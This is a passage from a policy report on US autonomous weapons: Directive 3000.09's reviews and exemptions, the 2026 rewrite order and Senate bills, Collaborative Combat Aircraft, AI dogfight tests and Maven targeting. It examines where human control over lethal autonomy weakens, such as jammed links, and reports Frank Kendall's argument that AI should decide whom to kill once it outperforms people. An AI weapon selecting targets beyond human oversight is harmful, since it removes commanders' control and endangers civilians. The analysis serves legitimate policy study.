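The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. If the algorithms, targets, missions or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially after approval, the weapon needs a new review.

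The first review comes fairly late in a weapon's life. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that handles the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it did not cover the science and technology phase, Breaking Defense reported. Engineers can therefore build and test an early version without the three officials' approval. But a military service cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype, because the directive counts any weapon available for operational use as fielded.

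Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that the military does not intend to have any autonomous mode. The second is supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against very fast or very numerous attacks. This exemption is close to Work's exception for machine speed and includes both the reaction-time and volume arguments. The third is supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and the fourth is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

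The 2023 revision added the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. The exemption is worded surprisingly broadly. It does not require the attack to be fast or large, and it does not directly protect human lives, since nobody is on board. As the Pentagon builds more drones, it will cover more situations. The revision also allowed a weapon to defend a base from another location over a network.

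Both exemptions for defensive weapons cover only "materiel" targets, which excludes guns that aim at people. The 2012 version made the same exclusion in plainer words. But materiel normally means military equipment, including tanks and aircraft, which usually have people inside, so the restriction protects infantry from automatic fire better than it protects pilots.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Work's old position, to waive the senior review. The waiver is also justified by speed, but here the time saved is weeks or months of paperwork. It removes the two approvals but not the separate requirements for legal review, realistic testing and human judgment, so an urgent weapon still has to meet the directive's standards, although fewer people would check that it does.

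### Three weapons in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding which weapons need the senior review. It can be applied to three hypothetical weapons that officials have not approved before: a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles, a missile that searches an area for tanks, and an armed drone that picks its own targets.

| Question | Ship defense gun | Tank-hunting missile | Armed drone |
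|---|---|---|---|
| Does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No | Yes, if an operator picked a particular formation; no, if it may attack any tank | No |
| Is it a supervised defense of a base or crewed platform against fast or massed attack? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it a supervised defense of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel? | Not needed | No | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Not needed | No | No |
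| Senior review | None | None for a particular formation; two approvals for any tank | Two approvals |

The gun easily qualifies for the exemption, but the definition of "operator-supervised" poses a problem. It requires that an operator be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the gun mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the operator may have a second or two to do so. The exemption exists because some attacks are too fast for people to counter, yet it relies on a person to stop a mistake in time.

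The exemption is also limited to intercepting attacks, so not every defensive weapon qualifies. Frank Kendall's example of a tank that automatically shoots back at whoever fired on it would probably need the senior review, because the tank would strike the attacker, who might be a soldier on foot.

The hardest case is a missile that finds its target after launch. The directive counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The directive sets no minimum probability. Just Security illustrates the problem with a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

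Tanks driving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometers. The submunitions in Work's CBU-105 example searched an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, roughly 4,500 times smaller. In an area that small, "those tanks" and "any tanks there" mean nearly the same thing, but the larger area could also contain other tanks, or vehicles the software misclassifies as tanks. A drone that cannot distinguish the original formation from the rest is in practice attacking a type of target. The sensible reading is that it has become an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review, but the directive does not state when that happens.

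The drone needs both approvals, and the Pentagon may use it if the officials grant them. Such weapons exist elsewhere. Ukrainian intelligence called Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, an autonomous loitering weapon, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

The directive classifies weapons partly by how the military intends to use them, so the same drone can often count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under a supervisor, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve the final attack. The directive forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without approval, unless the new use is itself exempt. However, this rule relies on people to follow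 it in wartime, when the drone would already be physically able to attack without an operator's approval.

That rule is hardest to follow when communications are lost. The 2012 version explicitly required that, if an uncrewed platform lost contact, its semi-autonomous weapons not select targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version has no separate rule on this. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to the same result, but the older wording gave engineers a clearer design requirement.

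### The human in the loop

The directive has never banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

Officials have nonetheless continued to misstate the policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones. In February 2021 he said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point, which CSIS called "simply wrong". His mistake is striking because one of the directive's clearest exemptions covers supervised weapons that shoot down drones attacking a base.

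In June 2026 a Defense Department official made a similar claim in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official cited the directive as saying that the military had always kept an operator in the loop for its autonomous capabilities. One could defend the statement by saying that a person decides to switch on every weapon, but that definition of "in the loop" is too broad to be useful, because it would also cover a soldier burying a land mine.

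The two mistakes have different consequences. Pelini's could have discouraged the military from using automatic defenses that its own policy allowed. The 2026 statement went to the public while Congress was considering whether to write limits into law, and a senator who believed it might conclude that the limit already existed.

### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In March 2019, six years after the senior review was introduced, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The reason is unclear from the statement. The prospect of three senior officials examining a weapon may have discouraged the services from proposing one, the technology may not have been ready, or program managers may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

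The Pentagon became less open after the 2023 revision. For *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), DefenseScoop asked several times whether any weapon had gone through the review, but the department declined to discuss particular weapons. At a conference that August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said, "We have started that process," but added that the details were classified. The remark could mean that a weapon was under review or only that the new procedures were in use.

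Little has become public since. In July 2026 Just Security found no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no Pentagon statement that it had not. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about waivers of the directive, including which weapon each one concerns, why it was necessary and how long it should last. Committee members can therefore check whether waivers for "urgent military need" have become routine, but everyone else still has to rely on what the Pentagon says.

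### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Previously the department only had to reissue, update or cancel it every ten years.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives little indication of what the new text should contain. The update must take account of rapidly changing AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for commanders to remain accountable. An official could use the first aim to argue for dropping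 the senior review and the others to argue for keeping it.

The memorandum comes closest to a standard of human control over weapons with the term "controllable", which means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet this standard, and perhaps so would someone who fixed the software after a bad strike. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Its main argument for acting quickly is that competitors were developing autonomous technology and using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

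Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected to the planned revision in a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, which DefenseScoop obtained (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). He argued, mainly on military grounds, that weaker testing could get American troops killed by their own weapons. It could also kill civilians in countries that host American forces, and those countries might then close their bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for autonomous weapons, had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

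The point about deliberate tricks is the most original part of the letter. An ordinary test measures how often a weapon fails by accident, but an enemy who wants a particular failure will keep looking for a way to cause it, and may value the political damage more than the weapon itself. No draft of the rewrite was public, so Gallego was guessing that it would weaken the safeguards. He asked for answers by 26 June and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

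Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the existing text could already accommodate new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, argued for frequent revision, predicting that any policy would be out of date within six months. Both views are plausible, and together they suggest keeping the general standards stable while updating the technical guidance often. Annual review of the whole directive makes that harder, because each review is another chance to remove a safeguard that has become inconvenient.

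Just Security wanted the rewritten directive to clarify its definitions. Its strongest example is a scattered tank formation, where how the terms are defined determines whether three senior officials review the weapon. It also asked how the directive should classify "agentic" systems, which are AI systems that plan operations and carry out several steps toward a goal. CSIS went further and proposed treating the whole kill chain, from sensor to weapon, as a weapon system.

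That proposal addresses a real gap. If software picks a target and a person approves it in ten seconds, the missile counts as semi-autonomous and the software may fall outside the directive entirely. But a kill chain includes many programs that change constantly. If each substantial change required a new senior review, the three officials would either delay the changes or start approving them without reading them. A tighter definition of "specific target group" would be less ambitious and easier to enforce. The Pentagon could, for example, limit how long after the last sighting, and over how large an area, a weapon may keep searching for the same group.

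The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no revised directive was public, although both earlier versions were. The memorandum required the Pentagon to issue an update, which does not necessarily mean publishing it, and separately required a classified annex. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the update was late or had taken effect in secret.

### Congress tries to write a rule of its own

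Just Security counted five senators who introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrats on the panels that handle defense spending and defense policy, introduced the most influential of these bills on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on 10 June.

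The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would put much of the directive into law, so a Defense Secretary could no longer weaken those parts unilaterally. It would extend the directive's reviews to AI that is not part of a weapon, make approvals expire after three years, and require a fresh review for some weapons that the Pentagon had previously exempted. It would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight.

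In other respects the bill is weaker than the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering would be the only official conducting the reviews, and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. At present three officials must agree, one of whom is responsible for policy rather than technology. The bill would also exempt any supervised weapon that intercepts fast or massed attacks, on the grounds that its targets are materiel, whether or not it defends a base or a crew. Exempt weapons would not have to meet the bill's requirement for human judgment in general use, whereas the directive applies that standard to exempt weapons too. A separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to them.

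The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by creating two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Because the levels measure danger, a commander who knows that a drone is at Level 2 knows that mistakes could kill people, but not whether a person has to approve each target, watch the attack or only give the order.

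The bill would allow weapons that no person continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense found, after a review, that the weapon was safer and more reliable for the job than supervised alternatives, and then notified Congress. Any of the defense committees could object within 30 days. This would be a considerable change from the present system, in which the Pentagon approves such weapons by itself and does not discuss them publicly. The provision also allows for the possibility that a machine may sometimes do better without a supervisor, which is consistent with the experiments on human-machine teams. The Secretary would need good comparative tests to support such a finding.

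The Senate committee's version is more definite about control. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that covered systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read literally, this would require at least a human on the loop, which the directive does not. A drone that hunts for targets while jamming cuts it off from its operator would have trouble complying.

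The committee would also create a record of failures and near misses. The Army's failure to learn from Patriot's near misses in 1991 shows why this could help. The Pentagon's testing office would be responsible for checking that the weapons work, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Without enough testers, the committee would have to rely mostly on the word of the people building the weapons that they met its requirements.

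The committee's text would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This provision is the easiest to enforce because nobody has to work out what level of human judgment is appropriate.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June, the day Trump signed his memorandum. It would tell the Pentagon to revise the directive itself and would leave the department more discretion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the revision would have to cover mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". That requirement may matter more than the House version's length suggests, because it would cover decisions that people and software make long before anyone launches a weapon.

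None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the defense bill, and six weeks later lawmakers were still arguing over what else to include.

### A promise without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

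A real agreement on this would weaken the rival argument, since each side would have less reason to fear that the other was handing its decisions to machines. But "involved" is even vaguer than "appropriate levels of human judgment". If it means that a person approves each shot, the United States already breaks the promise whenever a ship's crew switches Aegis to automatic. The promise would allow a drone that searches for its own targets if "involved" means only that a person orders the attack. The two governments would have to settle which meaning they had agreed to before either could accuse the other of a violation.

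## Uncrewed combat aircraft: from Loyal Wingman to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters. They are the nearest thing in production to what Robert Work called human-machine combat teaming. The Air Force promises that only a person will decide when a CCA fires. It kept that promise in July 2026, when a CCA fired a missile for the first time, but the operator faced only one simulated target. The promise will be harder to keep when the pilot in charge is under attack or jamming has cut the link to the aircraft.

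### From a spare F-16 to a new fleet

In March 2016 Work told an audience in Washington about an Air Force concept called Loyal Wingman. Pellerin reported that the Air Force would make an F-16 "totally unmanned" and pair it with an F-35, which would serve as a node in the battle network. Work expected uncrewed wingmen before uncrewed truck convoys, because vehicles that could drive themselves on and off paved roads would take time to develop.

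The Air Force later decided to buy new aircraft instead of converting old ones. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then its secretary, was planning for 1,000 CCAs, with at least two for each crewed fighter they accompanied. He told reporters the number was "somewhat arbitrary" and the final ratio would depend on what the technology could support, according to Janes' *Aiming high*.

The Air Force ordered two designs into production in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. General Atomics builds the FQ-42A Vengeance, which has some stealth features and can carry missiles inside its body. Anduril builds the FQ-44A Fury, which was developed from a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training and carries its weapons under its wings. Buying both is partly insurance, since Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, still called the program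 high-risk.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that he wanted at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, doing many of the missions that crewed fighters do today. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) put the fiscal year 2027 request at $996.5 million and the expected price at about $30 million per aircraft, roughly a third of an F-35, although officials said the actual price was coming in lower. At $30 million each, the request would buy at most 33 aircraft. The program office's nearer target is "150-plus by the end of the decade", but it could not order the first production lot until the 2027 budget was approved, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reported in June. If everything goes to plan, the first operational wingmen will arrive by about 2030, 14 years after Work's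 talk.

The Air Force buys the CCA's mission software separately from the aircraft. It owns the rules for how the two connect, so it can put one company's software in another company's jet. Six companies may compete for the software work, and Air Data News' *US Air Force moves CCA combat drones into production phase* reported that Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had begun a six-month contest to become the main supplier. Separate purchasing should make the software easier to improve. The Air Force could also greatly expand what a CCA does by itself through a software update alone.

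### Who does what

The tests and official statements of 2026 suggest roughly this division of labor:

| Function | Person | Aircraft and its software |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Sets the limits | Steers and keeps within the limits |
| Tactics | Gives the aircraft a task | Works out how to carry it out |
| Finding targets | Watches, and may send data from other sensors | Searches and tracks |
| Choosing the target | Orders an attack on a particular target | Receives the order |
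| Releasing the weapon | Decides whether to fire | Runs the firing sequence |

Pilots have begun to practice giving tasks to drones. In a test that General Atomics announced in May 2026, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground commanded an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for a CCA (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*). The Air Force expects F-22 pilots to be the first to direct operational CCAs in flight. It is also developing a portable ground station.

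The most informative weapons test was a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, which the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026. A prototype Fury fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for attacking aircraft too far away to see. An Anduril executive said in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, that the company's software took in data on a target's position and movement, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target, and the aircraft fired. Under the definitions in Directive 3000.09, the Fury acted as a semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop.

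A prototype Vengeance fired the same type of missile in November 2026, becoming the first aircraft of its kind to do so from an internal bay (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Both American shots were at "digital" targets, which existed only as data, whereas Turkey and Australia had each fired a missile from a similar aircraft at a real target drone in December 2025. A shot at a digital target can show that the aircraft obeys an order and releases the missile safely, but not whether the sensors, whose information limits how good the operator's decision can be, would have found the right aircraft in a crowded sky.

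The Air Force's release on the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements about autonomous weapon use that are not quite the same. It states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the program, as saying that the tests showed a CCA could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

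These statements agree if the pilot picks a target and the aircraft then finds a good position and fires at it. But suppose the pilot instead uses a setting like the one Paul Kaminski imagined and tells the aircraft to attack anything in a certain block of sky that does not identify itself as friendly. The CCA would then be an autonomous weapon that needs the Pentagon's senior review, even though the pilot still defined the parameters. The phrase "pilot-defined parameters" would cover both cases, but the promise of an exclusively human decision suggests the narrower reading, in which the pilot picks the target, and the July test followed that reading.

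For now, the number of shots is little reason for the Air Force to prefer the broader reading. A pilot directing two Furies, each carrying two missiles, has four shots to approve. That is manageable with a few minutes to spare, but harder while also flying a fighter and avoiding missiles. The volume argument becomes stronger if each pilot has six or eight wingmen, so choosing the ratio of wingmen to pilots, which Kendall left open in 2023, is partly a decision about human control.

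The value of a pilot's approval also depends on what the pilot knows about the target. The Air Force wants to send CCAs ahead of crewed fighters with infrared sensors, which are hard to jam and don't emit signals that would reveal them. A pilot farther back may then know about a target mainly from the CCA that would fire at it, and can mostly check only whether the request to fire makes sense. A second CCA looking from another angle, or a radar plane, might supply independent information.

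### When the link fails

A human operator cannot literally keep command "at all times," as promised, when an enemy has jammed the radio link. Many drones respond to a lost link with an automatic procedure, such as flying home. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes that more autonomy could let them continue the mission instead. The Air Force's statement on the July shot does not explain which a CCA would do, but its ban on autonomous weapon use implies some limits.

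A CCA that has lost its link can keep flying, avoid threats, record sensor data, act as a decoy, and return to its controller or base, none of which requires it to choose someone to kill. It should not attack a new target, because no operator has selected one.

The hard case is when the link fails after the pilot has ordered an attack. Suppose the target is an aircraft 80 kilometers away and the CCA is not yet close enough to fire. A person has chosen the target, so completing the attack would fit the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the pilot can no longer cancel it, even after learning that the target is an airliner. A cautious rule would make the order expire after a short time, or as soon as the CCA lost track of the target, even briefly. This would be stricter than the rule for the AIM-120 missile, which nobody can reliably call back after launch, whether a CCA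 or a crewed fighter fires it.

Any such rule has a military drawback. If a CCA cannot shoot without a link, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, which is cheaper than shooting it down. Commanders who lose aircraft this way will want permission to let the next ones fire on their own.

Better radio links would relieve some of this pressure. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a controller 20 kilometers from a CCA reaches it with 100 times the power of an identical transmitter 200 kilometers away, and the enemy needs a much stronger jammer. This favors controlling CCAs from a nearby cockpit. A command center has more people and more time to check a target, but its link is longer. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines how the military should command a network of CCAs, a choice that will affect how often a CCA cannot reach a human. The ground-based F-35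 test and the July missile shot both relied on beyond-line-of-sight links, which made the tests practical but may not suit use near an enemy's jammers.

### Dogfights and the argument from speed

The best-known evidence that pilots are too slow comes from dogfights, in which aircraft fight at close range. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, for which eight teams had written programs to fly a simulated F-16. The winning program, by a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in the same simulator wearing a virtual-reality headset. The program won all five one-on-one, guns-only fights, and the pilot never scored a hit. Shield AI, which later bought Heron, is now one of three companies competing to supply the CCA's software.

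The simulation favored the program in at least two ways. The program received its opponent's exact position and speed at every moment, while the pilot had to find the other aircraft by sight. It also often fired while the two jets flew straight at each other. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft might collide, so the pilot had trained throughout his career to avoid a move at which the program excelled. A simulated crash does no damage, although the same risk might be reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft in a real war.

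The contest showed that a program with perfect information could maneuver and aim better than an expert. This was a substantial result, but the contest left out most of what makes it difficult to decide whether to shoot, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software can fly. DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. The flights ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The two jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered that distance in a little over a second.

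Defense One (2024) reported that officials would not say who won, so the public cannot use the flights to compare the software with a pilot. The flights did prove that the software could fly a real jet safely near another one, which was their main purpose. The Air Force later disclosed that the two aircraft had exchanged data throughout the dogfight (TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*), so the AI still had help locating its opponent, which a real enemy would not have provided.

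Tests in April 2026 removed some of that help. An infrared sensor under the X-62A tracked a T-38 training jet, and the AI used the data to steer into position to attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests of stronger rules to keep the software within limits set by its users. The intercepts improved on the weakest part of the earlier tests because the AI could now track its target with its own sensor, but it still did not have to work out whether the target was hostile.

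Speed is a very strong argument for autonomy in close-range maneuvering, because a person who had to approve each turn of an uncrewed jet in a dogfight would lose. It is also a strong argument for autonomy in dodging missiles, which Lockheed's software has practiced on the X-62A (Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*). Neither task requires giving the machine authority to kill, so the Air Force can delegate both while a person still decides whether to fire.

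The argument is weaker for the long-range missile shots that are the CCA's first job. If two aircraft start 80 kilometers apart and fly at each other at 300 meters a second each, and a pilot takes 10 seconds to approve a shot, they are still 74 kilometers apart when the CCA fires. Those ten seconds can matter if the enemy has equally good missiles and is about to fire too, but they are enough time to look at a target and decide, and the pilot can often do the checking before the CCA comes into range. If a CCA does end up in a dogfight, where a gun shot allows no such delay, the pilot could select the opposing aircraft as its target once and leave the timing of each burst to the software, much as Work accepted for the submunitions of a CBU-105.

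### Kendall's changing answer

In 2016, Kendall doubted that human-machine teams would keep beating machines working alone, but he also said that Work might be right. He was more definite as Air Force secretary. At the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023, he said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he added that people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene.

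This is an odd kind of supervision, since stopping the machine would mean defeat. If he was right, humans would have to exercise their real control earlier, through the machine's design, its testing and the orders they gave it. General David Perkins had made a similar point about artillery shells in 2016.

At the same forum Kendall, who had worked as a human rights lawyer, said that laws apply to people and not machines, so the Pentagon had to work out whom to hold responsible for what an AI does. In July 2024 he told Breaking Defense that the candidates included the user, the designer, the tester and someone in the chain of command (*When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?*). He did not claim to have an answer. The CCA makes the problem a little worse, because one company may build the aircraft and another its software.

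He also said in that interview that the Air Force would keep "meaningful human control", but that this left "a lot of gray space" about how sure one had to be that a target was a threat. A rule about who decides does not specify how much evidence they need. For example, a pilot who approves a shot on a 60 percent chance that the target is hostile keeps human control but may still kill the wrong people.

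Kendall's generals sounded more like Work. At the 2023 forum, General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the future was "about human-machine teaming" and that the CCA would get the service there. A year later, Gordon (2024), in *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*, reported that the Air Force said it still needed a human in the loop. Kendall's position and his generals' both supported buying the same aircraft, which may be why the service never had to choose between them publicly. Allvin's successors say they are building a CCA with a person approving each shot, which by Kendall's reasoning would lose to an enemy aircraft that did not wait for human approval.

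Part of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of fight each had in mind. In May 2024 Kendall rode in the X-62A while its AI chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He later said that the AI was as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft and would beat a tired or inexperienced one. He was especially impressed that whenever the jets sank to their minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI climbed and resumed the maneuver. This was a small example of human control without approval, since people had set the altitude limit and the AI kept to it. The ride was good evidence about the AI's flying but offered none about choosing targets. After the flight Kendall himself said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, Fortune (2024) reported.

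By July 2026, after leaving office, he had gone further. Once an AI was better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he told a discussion in Washington, "let the AI do it". He said the AI had to start out better than a person at his or her best, and testing had to make the military confident of this (Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026)). In 2016 he had mainly worried that ruthless enemies would delegate more. He now argued that delegation could be right even without an enemy to keep up with, because people get frightened and tired.

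This is a better argument than the one from speed, but it depends on measuring whether people or machines decide better. Kendall's example was a soldier on a rifle range shooting at pop-up targets, where every target has a correct answer and the Army can repeat the test as often as it wants. An air battle over the Taiwan Strait would include aircraft with damaged transponders, airliners off course and enemy aircraft trying to look like both. The Air Force could test a CCA against many such cases in simulation, but the value of the results would depend on whether its engineers had thought of the cases that would arise in combat.

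Kendall also made a point that weighs against giving a CCA more freedom to fire. He said that many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer stop them in traffic, because programmers could tell the robot not to shoot at all. A robot can hold its fire because it has no life to protect, and so can an uncrewed jet. Waiting 10 seconds for confirmation may kill a pilot, but with a CCA it may only cost the Air Force a $30 million aircraft. Losing the CCA could also expose the crewed fighter behind it, but removing the pilot should often make it easier to wait for a human decision.

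## JADC2 and Maven: faster targeting with a human approving

In early 2026 American commanders struck about 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, whereas a pilot directing two Collaborative Combat Aircraft has at most four shots to approve. The commanders' staffs used the Maven Smart System, software that picks out possible targets, suggests how to strike them and passes strike requests up the chain of command. The Pentagon maintains that a person makes every final decision, and no public evidence contradicts this. But software now does much of the work that leads to each decision, and the Pentagon aims to speed up the whole process.

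### What JADC2 was meant to connect

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort, begun in 2019, to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. If an Air Force plane finds an enemy ship, the best weapon against it may be an Army missile on a nearby island. But the services bought their radars, radios and command software separately, and many of these cannot exchange data, so people had to transfer the information manually. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in March 2026 that handling a target used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right".

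The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for JADC2 divided command and control into sensing, making sense of the information and acting on it, with the goal of doing all three faster than an adversary. This made the argument for outpacing a rival official policy, and there is still no obvious limit to how fast decisions would need to become. The strategy kept the commander in place and called for automation and AI to speed up the commander's decisions.

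Robert Work had described something similar in his January 2017 interview with Eliason. Machines in his battle network would exchange data while the human "literally just watches the information flow" and steps in when a decision is needed. That sounds more like a human on the loop than in it. On paper, the system the Pentagon has since built gives people more to do, because a strike requires human approval.

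Progress was slow. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. According to CSIS, the GAO also found that the services were duplicating each other's work, restricting access to data and learning little from each other's experiments. Because the program is meant to speed up decisions, it should at least measure how long they take, and ideally how good they are.

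By 2026 the effort had become CJADC2, with a "C" for "combined" to include allies. The Pentagon describes it as a set of connected capabilities rather than a single system, and Maven has become the most important of them. On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A large part of the military now uses the same system, although the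 complete network does not exist yet.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

In April 2017, Work founded Project Maven with a memo that set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. He put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, in charge. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Cukor had belonged to the group working on the Third Offset Strategy and had argued there that the strategy should concentrate on AI.

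The Maven team began with drone video because the military had far more of it than analysts could watch. Commercial satellite imagery presents a similar problem. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Google helped build Maven's first software but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

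At this stage Maven was a clear case of what Work called human-machine collaboration. The software searched the video, and an analyst decided what the objects meant. But Cukor also wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, which the Maven Smart System does. The screen that shows a suspicious vehicle now lists the aircraft that could attack it. This saves time but removes some of the handoffs at which another person might have asked questions.

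Large language models came later. Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude to classified networks from late 2024, and it became the language model inside Maven. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out over limits on its use. Analysts can ask such a model questions in ordinary English and use it to summarize documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Claude was one part of the larger Maven system, as Defense One (2026) explained after some reports published since the start of the Iran war gave the impression that Claude was running the targeting.

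### One target, from detection to strike

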